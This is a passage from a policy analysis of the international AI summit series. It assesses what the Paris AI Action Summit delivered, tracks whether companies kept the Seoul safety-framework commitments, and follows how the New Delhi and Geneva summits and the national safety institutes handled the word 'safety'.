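Several of the subjects that brought in new ministries and groups were older than the word "action" in the summit's name, so the word doesn't explain most of these additions either. Culture and the environment became prominent later, most likely because France was the host. France has defended its artists in international negotiations for decades, and it had plenty of nuclear electricity to offer. Participants came from a wider range of countries largely because Bouverot wanted to include those without large AI industries and because India was chosen as co-chair.

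*The trends that shaped the Paris AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the British consultancy Public First, attributes the summit's conclusions to wider forces at work almost since Bletchley. Those forces probably affected attendance too. By 2025 many more companies were selling or using AI than in 2023, and more governments had a policy on it, so more people would have asked to attend any AI summit.

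The best evidence that the name affected the guest list is in the press kit, where the organisers wrote that they had invited people from companies and civil society "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit". If they applied that as a test, it would have favoured people with projects to show over people warning of dangers. But they also claimed to invite people "on an inclusive basis", and nobody appears to have identified a safety group that France turned away for lack of commitment. The leaders of the frontier laboratories had projects to show and would have come either way.

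The name most plausibly affected the Business Day. France Digitale would have held its yearly event anyway, but the summit's organisers had to decide whether to include it in the official programme. A day of product stands and investor meetings seemed to fit the title "AI Action Summit". A French AI Safety Summit with the same five tracks might have drawn nearly as many people and most of the same ministries, but its organisers would have found it awkward to make that day official.

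## What the promise of action delivered

Five days before the Paris summit, Bouverot told a committee of deputies to expect two concrete initiatives, a foundation for public-interest AI and a coalition for sustainable AI. On 9 February, Macron announced a third result, €109 billion of private investment. Clara Chappaz listed all three among the summit's achievements before the same committee in March, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). Bouverot had said in July 2024 that Paris should produce concrete results rather than more voluntary promises, and there is now enough of a record to judge the summit by that standard.

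The organisers did not always apply it strictly. In the Convergence AI challenges alone, the French government counted "over 30 key deliverables", including international collaborations and "major milestone achievements" as well as working demonstrators. Bruno Fuchs, who chaired Bouverot's hearing, was stricter. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, after a deputy asked about Bloom, an open language model that French public researchers had helped to build, Fuchs said that anyone could make "annonces éblouissantes" (dazzling announcements) and asked whether the model still existed. Bouverot replied that researchers could still get it online.

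### The foundation, Current AI

Current AI launched on the summit's second day with $400 million in pledges. According to its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), it would fund datasets in fields such as healthcare and education, open tools and standards, and accountability work, including audits of AI systems. Martin Tisné, the summit's envoy for public-interest AI, founded Current AI. He also ran one of its main funders, the AI Collaborative, which belongs to eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy.

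Tisné thought the main shortage was data, not computing power. He told Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, that much of the data needed to help cure cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Governments often have it but do not make it easy to use. He also wanted smaller models for particular uses, which he considered easier to deploy safely. Macron's launch statement was more about industry. He said the foundation would share computing power as well as data, and help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe".

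The $400 million was meant to be an initial sum. Fuchs gave the target as €2.5 billion over five years, although funders such as the MacArthur Foundation give it in dollars (*New partnership to promote public interest AI*). Either way, the target works out to 500 million a year, the amount Bouverot's commission had proposed in March 2024 for an international fund with much the same purpose.

Governments, companies and charities were all to contribute, but the launch announcement did not give each group's share. The core partners were the French government, four philanthropic organisations and two companies, Google and Salesforce. Eight other governments, including those of Germany, Kenya and Chile, pledged to support the partnership and advance inclusive AI. The announcement listed no sums for these eight, so their part looks much like another voluntary commitment.

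*Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that total commitments were just over $400 million by July 2026, including €100 million from France. The total had therefore hardly grown in seventeen months. Current AI had promises for about a sixth of its target after more than a quarter of the five years had passed. There seems to be no public figure for how much of the promised money had arrived.

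Current AI had also only just begun to spend. Stanciuc reported first grants totalling $3.2 million, less than 1% of the commitments, to four organisations in countries including Kenya and Lebanon. Its work also included a device for India called Suno Sutra. Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, who used to run AI strategy at Mozilla, wanted to build a "public option" for AI as free and open as the early web.

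A new foundation needs time to hire people and choose projects, so the small grants are not yet a sign of failure. Current AI is still the best evidence that the promise of "action" led to something concrete, because it is a working organisation with money to give away and it came directly out of the summit's preparations. But pledges are voluntary, and most of the $400 million may not have been paid yet.

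The body's independence is also in question, because it is supposed to offer an alternative to companies like Google, and Google is a core funder. Bdeir answered that the backers were "not investors" and expected no return. But a funder that expects no return can still influence an organisation by deciding whether to renew its support.

### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

France launched the coalition with two UN bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). UNEP (2025) announced over 100 partners on the day of the launch, while the French Ministry of Ecology's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) gives the number as 91.

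By spring 2026, the Coalition for Sustainable AI had grown to about 220 members and had the support of 23 countries and international organisations, according to its presentation for new members. Joining is easy because the coalition is not a legal entity and does not ask for money. Members endorse a shared vision but do not have to endorse one another's projects. They can advertise their projects in an online directory, the Initiatives Hub, which by 2026 listed 25 projects to make AI itself greener and 41 that used AI to help the environment. The coalition said in its founding paper that it did not intend to start initiatives of its own.

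Bouverot had promised the deputies something more ambitious: the coalition would create an observatory to measure the impact of AI, from data centres to individual queries and industrial uses. Better measurement was needed. ITU's *Navigating the intersect of AI environment and energy for a sustainable future* summarises a 2025 workshop at which Tim Smolcic of the bank HSBC said that assessments of AI's footprint were hard to compare. Companies had no standard tools and did not agree on which stages of a system's life to count. They often left out water and used estimates when they could have used measurements.

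The observatory in the 2026 presentation belongs to the International Energy Agency, which studies AI and energy, and the coalition's role is to promote the observatory. The coalition's main publication is a roadmap for standards, released in 2025. Three standards bodies, the ITU, ISO and IEEE, worked on it, with contributions from experts at companies such as Thales and Philips. ITU's *Towards a coordinated global approach to AI environmental sustainability standardization* (2026) updates it. A roadmap is a reasonable first step when everyone measures differently, but it does not show how much electricity a given model uses.

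By 2026 the coalition's organisers had dropped their early reluctance to start projects. They planned a guide, due in the second half of the year, to help public bodies buy sustainable AI, and a competition to compress models so that they use less energy. The project closest to Bouverot's promise comes from Resilio, a member company that wants to assess the whole life cycle of generative AI using up to 16 environmental indicators. It hopes to finish by the Swiss summit in 2027. In spring 2026 only one company, the cloud provider Exoscale, had confirmed it would take part.

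The presentation also lists conference attendance among the coalition's achievements, citing nine events in 2025 alone. This is an awkward achievement to claim, because Bouverot had wanted more than meetings. The roadmap is a concrete product, but so far the coalition has done more to connect people who care about AI's energy use than to measure that use.

### The €109 billion

Macron announced the investment on French television the evening before the summit opened. He called it France's equivalent of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners had announced in the United States a few weeks earlier. The money was to arrive "in the coming years" and go mostly to data centres. *IA : avec l’annonce de « 109 milliards d’euros d’investissements » privés* (Piquard, 2025), an article in *Le Monde*, described the main pledges.

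| Investor | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, with French partners | €30–50 billion | A data-centre campus, at a site still to be chosen | Not given |
| Brookfield (Canada) | €20 billion | A large data centre in Cambrai and related infrastructure | By 2030 |
| Bpifrance | €10 billion | French AI companies and other parts of the industry | By 2029 |
| Iliad | €3 billion | AI, including €2.5 billion for data centres | Not given |
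| Mistral | "Several billion" | Its own data centre south of Paris | To open within months |

These pledges come to between €63 billion and €83 billion, plus an unspecified amount from Mistral. Other investors must account for the rest, and Macron also mentioned Orange and Thales. The total was less exact than it looked, since the Emirati pledge alone could vary by €20 billion. Some of the money may also have been public, because Bpifrance is a state bank and Macron may have included its €10 billion.

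In March 2025 Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired Chappaz's hearing, asked how the government would follow up on such commitments. Chappaz repeated the €109 billion in her opening statement but did not say how anyone would track it. There still seems to be no public tally of how much investors have contracted or built. EGE's *Souveraineté numérique : la France doit se « Data-Centrer »* (2026), a report by master's students at a Paris school of economic intelligence, describes the whole sum as "mobilised" since the summit, which could mean anything from announced to built.

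At the Choose France meeting in June 2026, companies announced €93 billion of investment, largely for AI data centres. *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026) found that only €45 billion of this was a firm contractual commitment, all of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank intends to build three data centres in northern France by 2031, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*. The rest of the €93 billion consisted of conditional maximums and plans spread over several years. If the 2025 pledges were sorted in the same way, the firm part might also turn out to be much smaller than the headline figure.

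SoftBank's pledge at Choose France, an event outside the summit series, also suggests that the investment did not depend much on the AI summit. The Emirati project was part of a separate agreement that the French and Emirati governments had signed on 6 February. Chappaz herself attributed France's appeal to its stable, low-carbon nuclear electricity, which would have been just as attractive without a summit. The Paris meeting did give investors a date by which to announce something, and it may have persuaded a few to promise more, but the word "action" in its name seems unlikely to have mattered to any of them.

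The investment was also in tension with the coalition's aims. Piquard noted that spending on this scale might blur the summit's message about sustainable AI. The Shift Project, a member of the coalition, was among the groups warning that data centres could compete for electricity with cars and new factories. Macron replied that French electricity was clean and that the country exported some of it. This answers the concern about carbon emissions well, but it does not help places where the local grid is short of capacity. Marseille had already considered a moratorium on new data centres.

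The €109 billion in investment promises is the weakest of the three results by Bouverot's standard. The promises were voluntary, and nobody has published a record of how many the investors have kept.

### What Bletchley and Seoul produced

The work that began under the name of safety has lasted better than its critics in Paris might have expected. Bengio's group published an interim report in 2024, a full report in 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026. Governments received a new edition in each of the three years after Bletchley, even though the signatories in Paris had not mentioned the report.

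The safety institutes also outlasted the meeting. Britain's began work quickly because the government had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce months before Bletchley and turned it into the institute. Six months after Bletchley, leaders in Seoul called for a larger international network of institutes, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts. An institute with staff and a government budget meets Bouverot's definition of a deliverable at least as well as Current AI does. Her complaint that the first two summits had mostly produced voluntary commitments was therefore a little unfair to Bletchley.

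It was fairer to Seoul, where the best-known result was a set of company promises on safety. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the list in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) grew to twenty, with the last addition three days before the Paris summit. Each company was supposed to publish a safety framework before that summit.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tracks which companies have done so. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing. *Frontier Safety Policies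 for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight companies that failed to keep the promise, including all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.

Mistral, the leading French AI company, was also one of the six. The French organisers had said they would use the Paris summit to review existing commitments, and Mistral had not kept its own. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had meanwhile publicly supported the launch of Current AI.

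Twelve of the twenty companies have adopted frameworks, but that figure overstates what the Seoul summit achieved, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before it. Only nine of the other seventeen wrote one, though those nine include Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gave all twelve frameworks low scores on 65 criteria, which covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for them. Stelling and her colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, thought low scores might be natural for a young field compared with industries such as aviation, which have managed risks for decades. But they also found many promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

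Still, the voluntary frameworks have given lawmakers a starting point. Stelling and colleagues note that new laws increasingly build them into reporting requirements. When Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, he said they would need formal regulation behind them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Willing partners and who checks them

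One defence of Paris is that small groups of willing partners get more done than texts that everybody has to accept. The final statement was vague, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it anyway. But Britain did join the Coalition for Sustainable AI, whose *Members & Supporters* page now lists fourteen governments, including those of India, South Korea and Kenya. No government could block Current AI by withholding its signature. Tisné thought most countries had good reason to work together this way. He told Kahn that countries that were "not the U.S. and not China" were more in the same boat than they thought.

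The usual reply is that nobody checks voluntary commitments, an objection Haddad had made in 2024. It applies more strongly to the coalition, whose members have promised nothing that anyone could count, than to the companies that signed in Seoul. Those companies had each promised a framework by a particular date, and the list of signatories was public, so METR could count the missing frameworks without any official powers. Self-selected partners can also choose terms that require very little of them, which may partly explain the coalition's rapid growth.

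The Paris statement, a consensus text, is at least as hard to check as the coalition's shared vision. But the organisers seem to have been wrong to treat a concrete result as the opposite of a voluntary commitment. The promise of a framework by February 2025 was voluntary but specific, while the €109 billion announcement was too loose to verify. The French government could fix much of this by publishing a list of the promised data centres with the status of each one. Current AI could do the same for the money it has received.

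These records can't show what the name contributed, because too many of the projects had other origins. Bouverot's commission proposed a fund for public-interest AI before anyone publicly used the name "AI Action Summit". The environment ministry was convening standards bodies months before the coalition existed, and data-centre investors were looking for electricity. The same problem arises with the word "safety" in the earlier summit's name. Britain set up its taskforce before it held a summit, and three leading companies already had safety frameworks when they promised to write them. They made that promise at the Seoul summit, which had neither "safety" nor "action" in its title.

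## What India and Switzerland did with the name

Only the French summit used the word "action" in its name. India called its own the AI Impact Summit, and Switzerland chose a title with no theme word, the Geneva AI Summit 2027. Internal drafts from 2025 by the Swiss department that covers communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA) have since become public and describe how the series works. According to UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), there is no formal procedure for choosing hosts, only an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next host. Each host can therefore decide whether to keep the previous name.

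### From "action" to "impact"

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced in Paris in February 2025 that India would hold a follow-up summit. The new name was public by 13 June 2025, the date on the Coalition for Sustainable AI's notice of a public consultation for the "Indian AI Impact Summit 2026", though there may be earlier uses. Nobody seems to have said publicly who proposed the word "Impact". Officials at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology most likely chose the name, since the ministry organised the summit through its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission.

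Indian officials explained "impact" much as Bouverot had explained "action". IndiaAI's *About the Summit*, under the heading "A Time for Impact", promised to move "from high-level political statements to demonstrable impact". It said a gap persisted between the world's aspirations for AI and "the reality on the ground". Bouverot had made that complaint about Bletchley and Seoul, and the Indian officials made it after Paris too, though they listed the French summit among the meetings whose momentum they wanted to build on.

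France helped promote the new name. On 16 December 2025 India and France held an event called "From Action to Impact" at the UN headquarters in New York, according to India's Press Information Bureau (2025). Clara Chappaz, by then France's ambassador for AI, took part. French officials evidently saw "impact" as the next step after "action", or at least were happy to present it that way.

One difference between the two words is that "action" refers to what governments and companies do, whereas "impact" refers to the effects of AI, which can be good or bad. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for the summit, used "impact" in this neutral sense when he told reporters, as quoted by Outlook Business, "We are measuring AI's impact on human society". He gave farming and weather forecasting as examples of the good effects and warned of risks to society. But in Davos in January he had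 used the word more narrowly, to mean economic growth as distinct from safety. According to New Kerala's *India's AI Summit Aims for Impact, Accessibility & Safety in Global South*, he listed the summit's three aims as economic impact, access to AI for India and other developing countries, and safety.

None of these explanations includes an argument against the word "safety" like the one Bouverot gave in Washington. By 2025 India didn't need one, because two hosts had already left the word out. The Atlantic Council (2025), an American think tank, noted that Britain had billed its meeting as being about safety, while India chose "impact". In *The India AI Impact Summit 2026*, an AI Now Institute essay, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote that the original vision of a safety summit "has diluted over time" and described each summit as a tussle between the host's ambitions, political realities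 and the AI industry. They are right that the vision has been diluted, but most of that had happened before India took over.

### Safety as one of seven groups

India organised the summit around three principles, called sutras: people, planet and progress. Seven working groups, called chakras, prepared the discussions. One was called Safe and Trusted AI. The other six covered jobs and skills, social inclusion, scientific research, economic growth and public services, access to computing power and data, and "frugal" systems that need less energy and can run where resources are scarce.

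Several of these subjects continue themes from the French summit, which also had a track on work and included access to computing power and data under public-interest AI. Neither global governance nor culture, which the French had paired with innovation, had its own group in New Delhi.

Safety was one of seven themes, compared with one of five at the French summit, although the word was back in a heading, where the French had written only "trust". The group's task was also unlike anything at Bletchley. IndiaAI described it as closing a "governance gap" by enabling all nations to take part in overseeing AI, while supporting continued innovation. On this view, the problem is partly that only a few rich countries can test AI systems or decide what is acceptable. That is a fair criticism of Bletchley, where the new safety institutes were British and American, but it is more about who oversees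 AI than what they should look for. In its general case for the summit, IndiaAI listed lost jobs, bias and rising energy use as dangers, but did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

The French emphasis on products continued. The summit's third day opened with a session on the working groups' "key deliverables", according to Digital India's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* (2026). In its account of the session, the government also promised "collaborative action", so the word "action" from the French summit's title remained in use after the title changed.

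### Who came to New Delhi

The summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026 at the Bharat Mandapam convention centre. Delegations came from more than 100 countries, about as many as in Paris, and included over 20 heads of state and 60 ministers. Macron and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke at the opening ceremony. The heads of the leading laboratories also attended, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as did Mukesh Ambani, whose company Reliance is one of India's largest.

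Business was more central in New Delhi than in Paris, where start-ups and investors had met across the city from the heads of state. On the first day, Modi opened a trade exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries. It was popular enough for the organisers to keep it open until 21 February. Chief executives also met government leaders at a round table on the evening of the leaders' session.

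Like Macron, the hosts used the summit to announce investment. Vaishnaw reported pledges of over $250 billion for infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Microsoft said it was on track to spend $50 billion by the end of the decade on bringing AI to lower-income countries, which suggests at least some of that money was not new. The Indian government planned to add more than 20,000 graphics processors to the 38,000 it already offered through a national scheme, and the Indian laboratory Sarvam AI released two new language models. The $250 billion is harder to check than the processors and models, for the same reasons that Macron's €109 billion was hard to check.

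India also involved the public on a scale that no earlier host had tried. In 24 hours, a campaign run with Intel collected 250,946 pledges to use AI responsibly, a Guinness World Record. The organisers had hoped for 5,000.

### The declaration and the companies' promises

On the last day, Vaishnaw expected more than 80 countries to sign the final declaration, compared with the 58 on the Paris list. He also said that major AI companies had agreed to voluntary commitments and safety guidelines. India was returning to the Seoul summit's method of seeking voluntary commitments from companies, after Bouverot had wanted no new safety promises in Paris.

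Indian officials presented the risks of AI mainly as a matter of responsibility. Their closing announcement, Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes at Bharat Mandapam* (2026), claimed a "Strong Global Endorsement of India's Responsible AI Vision". Modi's phrase was "Manav AI", or human AI, by which he meant AI of, by and for humans. "Responsible" describes how people and companies behave, whereas governments at Bletchley had described what the models themselves might do, including catastrophic harm. A government can support responsible AI without accepting that any model is dangerous, so a long list of signatories would not show that countries agreed about the risks.

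Agreement on the science was weaker than it had been after Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio's group published the second full International AI Safety Report shortly before the summit, but *Time* reported that the United States had withheld its support. Tech Policy Press reported that the American delegation came to New Delhi with an agenda of "domination" and described AI as a race against China.

### A fairer guest list and a bigger trade fair

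The best argument for the Indian summit is that it was the first in the series to take place in a developing country. This addressed a real complaint. In their internal drafts, UVEK and EDA wrote that industrialised countries had dominated the first three meetings and that, apart from India, few representatives of the global South had been present, even in Paris. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider (2026), a Swiss ambassador who works on AI policy, praised India for bringing together "a diverse and distinguished group", but he was also accepting the role of next host, so praise was to be expected.

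Some of the criticism was about organisation. Bloomberg reported that a security lockdown before Modi's visit had left delegates without food or water. A private university displayed a robot dog as its own work until people online recognised it as a Chinese product, and officials told the university to clear its stand. These embarrassments had little to do with AI policy, though a summit without a large exhibition would have had fewer of them.

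The more serious objection concerned access to the leaders. A writer in Tech Policy Press argued that the chief executives' round table and the leaders' session gave "multinational corporations parity with sovereign governments", while civil society, unions and human rights defenders had no comparable platform. Another article there argued that India, like France before it, had treated the summit primarily as a trade event. Andrea Miotti had said much the same about Paris a year earlier, so both the trade focus and the complaints about it continued after the summit changed its name and moved to India.

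### A summit named after its city

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that Switzerland would host the next meeting. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of communications, had already expressed interest at the Bletchley and Paris summits. In December 2025 the Swiss were still waiting for India's official approval, and other countries also wanted to host. Switzerland had budgeted CHF 130,000 to win the bid, including a stand and an event at the New Delhi summit.

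The official title is Geneva AI Summit 2027, and the meeting is due to be held on 21 and 22 June at the Palexpo exhibition centre. There seems to be no public explanation for the missing theme word, but the internal drafts suggest that it was too early to choose one. In December 2025, UVEK and EDA thought that any subjects they set for the summit might be out of date within months, and a title with a purpose in it would have committed them sooner than they wanted. They were also keen to promote Geneva, which they believed was under pressure as a centre of diplomacy from New York, the Gulf states and American cuts. The city's name served that aim better than a theme word would have. South Korea had also named its summit after the host city.

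The drafts also show how Swiss officials understood the earlier names. They wrote that Sunak had wanted to draw attention to the safety risks of AI, which were then the main concern. They said the AI Action Summit concentrated on the measures needed to use AI in the public interest, and on presenting France as an innovative technology centre. The French organisers had said much the same, speaking about public-interest AI in Washington and about the economy in parliament. The Swiss officials did not mean this as criticism, since they thought Paris had brought the series to a new level of attention. They wanted Geneva to be a "national catalyst" for Swiss business, as they believed Paris had been for France.

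The Swiss summit has a motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", rather than a theme word. Like France before it, Switzerland has put safety under the heading of trust.

### From fundamental rights to safe use

Switzerland's aims changed between the first announcement and the detailed plan. On 25 June 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, said it intended to host a summit. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the government wanted to shape the debate on how to use and govern AI, strengthen the country as a research centre, and highlight "the importance of international law and fundamental rights". The document mentioned opportunities and risks, but not safety.

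On 12 August 2026 the government set two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The announcement does not mention international law or fundamental rights, though the government had earlier included rights in its description of the summit. But Rösti had told a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 July that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights, speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 states that Switzerland was chairing.

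The consultations in between may have encouraged a more practical approach. Federal offices and outside groups had sent in more than 80 suggestions for subjects by December 2025. In April 2026 GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarised a round table and 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produced principles but no implementation. They wanted things that other countries could reuse, such as audit templates, tools for small companies and pilot projects, and several suggested that Switzerland should offer "proof of implementation". Some participants thought the debate should move from "risk rhetoric" towards resilience and good practice. These views resembled Bouverot's in 2024. Contributors were also worried about autonomous weapons and surveillance, subjects on which Geneva has a special claim as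 the home of the Geneva Conventions. The organisers did not present the consultation as a representative survey.

In a speech published by the Swiss environment office BAFU, a Swiss official told the AI for Good summit, a yearly UN event in Geneva, that the country's two priorities, responsible innovation and technological progress, "reinforce one another". In *Geneva as a stage*, an interview for SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering sciences, Schneider presented Switzerland as a fair mediator between the great powers, with a middle way on regulation. France had also spoken of a third way, but Switzerland's offer may be more believable because it has less of an AI industry to protect.

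### A small budget and its sponsors

The department for the environment, transport, energy and communications (DETEC) leads the preparations with the foreign and economics ministries. On 12 August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate, responsible for overall coordination. She is a physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her role resembles Bouverot's, though Bouverot came from business. According to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), published by the federal communications office (OFCOM), Gianotti will help shape the summit's content and encourage initiatives that could come out of it.

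The government estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million. UVEK and EDA had estimated about CHF 5 million, which they compared with CHF 43 million for Britain and €13 million, excluding security, for France. They proposed to save money by inviting ministers instead of heads of state, whose security and protocol would have cost several million francs more. They argued that this set no precedent, because Seoul had been a ministerial meeting. Seoul was only partly ministerial, since leaders met by video on the first day. The August announcement promises a "high-level" summit but does not specify the level.

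The Swiss can also manage with a small budget because AI for Good draws thousands of people the same week. The officials expected more than 10,000 participants over the week but planned lunches at the summit for about 2,200. Rösti was confident in September that the summit would succeed despite its modest budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

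Some of the money comes from sponsors. In August the government promised that their contributions would not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The sponsorship offer from UVEK and EDA makes this harder to guarantee, though it dates from before the New Delhi summit and officials may have changed the terms since. For CHF 250,000 or more, a "gold" partner would get a seat on a panel in the official programme, six places at the invitation-only summit and two at a dinner for senior guests. Partners paying at least CHF 75,000 could hold their own event in the programme around the summit. A gold partner would not write the agenda but could speak on its topics, while a charity that could not afford the fee would need to be invited. The Swiss offer was at least written down, whereas nothing as detailed seems to be public about how companies obtained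 their places in Paris.

### What the later hosts kept from Paris

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Geneva, 2027 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme word in the title | Action | Impact | None |
| Preparations led by | President's special envoy | Electronics and IT ministry | DETEC, with a government delegate |
| Structure | Five tracks | Seven working groups | Two priorities |
| Place of safety | Part of the trust track | Safe and Trusted AI group | Part of the priority on trustworthy use |
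| Role of business | Separate business day | Trade exhibition and chief executives' round table | Sponsors with stands and panel seats (early offer) |
| New safety promises from companies | None requested | Voluntary commitments | Not known |

Both hosts kept most of the French redesign. India widened the agenda further. Switzerland has reduced it to two priorities, but "prosperity and progress for all" could cover almost any topic. Businesses have remained prominent and will help pay for the Geneva summit. The demand for concrete results has lasted best, with Indian officials and the people consulted in Switzerland both repeating the French objection to meetings that end in statements. Each new host has so far found this objection useful, which suggests that the earlier summits had not fully answered it.

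India replaced "action" with "impact" and Switzerland dropped the word without replacing it. Neither had to change much else about the French model to do so. Both also dropped culture as a main theme, although the Swiss budget includes an exhibition space for culture and society. New Delhi again had a large investment announcement, but the Swiss plans do not include one, and the amounts they discuss are for event costs such as catering and banners.

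The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028, Parmelin said in his announcement (Swissinfo, *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Emirati government does not appear to have announced a theme word, and for now the meeting is usually listed as the "AI Summit". The Emirates made the largest investment pledge in Paris, so the summit is unlikely to drop its economic side there.

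### Whether safety has regained ground

The word "safe" has returned to official use. It was in the name of an Indian working group and is in one of the two Swiss priorities, although it was missing from the Swiss announcement of June 2025. But the Swiss phrase is "safe use", which locates the danger in how people use AI, as Bouverot had done. In July Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). He did not mention models that escape control or help people to build weapons. Two days later he said he wanted international regulation of AI to be as lean as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

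Since then, most of the pressure to go further has come from outside the summit's organisation. In September 2026, 22 heads of state and government asked for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems (Reich, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*, 2026), though critics thought their plan would not solve the problem. In early October, members of the Swiss National Council from every parliamentary group demanded that the Geneva summit put global AI risks at its centre, according to *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026). That month, 30 members of the two chambers founded a parliamentary group on AI (Inside IT, *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich*, 2026).

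Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 other members of parliament wanted the Swiss government to use the summit to start work on a binding international agreement to control severe risks from particularly powerful AI. The government rejected the motion in November but said it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). A treaty would have been an ambitious aim for a two-day meeting, and GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace had concluded in April that Geneva should not be a "universal treaty process". The motion asked only for a process to begin, though even that went further than anything governments agreed at Bletchley.

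The government was more favourable to a set of motions, from all the parliamentary groups, calling for more ambition and the funding to match. Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician who supported them, wrote on 25 November that ministers had hesitated at first but now recommended that parliament adopt the motions. In *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, Andrey (2026) called for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy, large banks, and chemical and biological hazards. He also wanted independent testing, because AI companies still largely examine their own models. He suggested that the Swiss national institute for testing cybersecurity could also test AI, and that the motto be changed to "Innovation through Trust".

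Andrey's argument combines action with safety, which Paris had separated. He wants a summit that produces results, and complains in his first line about meetings that end with a group photograph. The results he wants are rules and tests for the most dangerous systems, which Max Tegmark and Markus Anderljung had asked of the "Action" summit in 2025. Six months before Geneva, the Swiss government is more open to the idea than France was, but the official programme does not yet include it. The preparatory "Road to Geneva" events have started to touch on the subject. One in Lausanne in September dealt with the sovereignty, security and governance of AI, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

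## Other bodies that dropped or kept the word "safety"

In 2025, three organisations that test AI models also dropped "safety" from their names: the British and American institutes founded at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the international network that linked them to similar bodies. The officials in charge mostly gave different reasons from Bouverot's, which suggests that they were not following France's example.

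### Vance's speech in Paris

On 11 February 2025 JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that AI safety had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago" and that his own subject was "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* picked out his line that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

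Some of Vance's reasoning was close to that of the French. He thought conferences on new technology were often "too risk averse", much as Bouverot had said that talk of safety discouraged people from taking the initiative. He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly help dominant companies, a suspicion Pouget had found in French policy too. But Vance wanted American AI to remain "the gold standard" worldwide and promised that the most powerful systems would come from the United States and run on American chips, whereas Bouverot's commission had wanted France to depend less on American companies. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over AI.

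Vance also complained about European rules on online content. He supported protecting children from online predators but objected to governments keeping adults from opinions that officials considered misinformation. The US government made a similar complaint about censorship four months later, when it renamed its AI safety institute.

### Britain chooses "security"

On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement also covered a new team and an agreement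 with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Officials almost certainly needed more than three days to prepare all this, so the renaming is unlikely to have been a reaction to Vance's speech.

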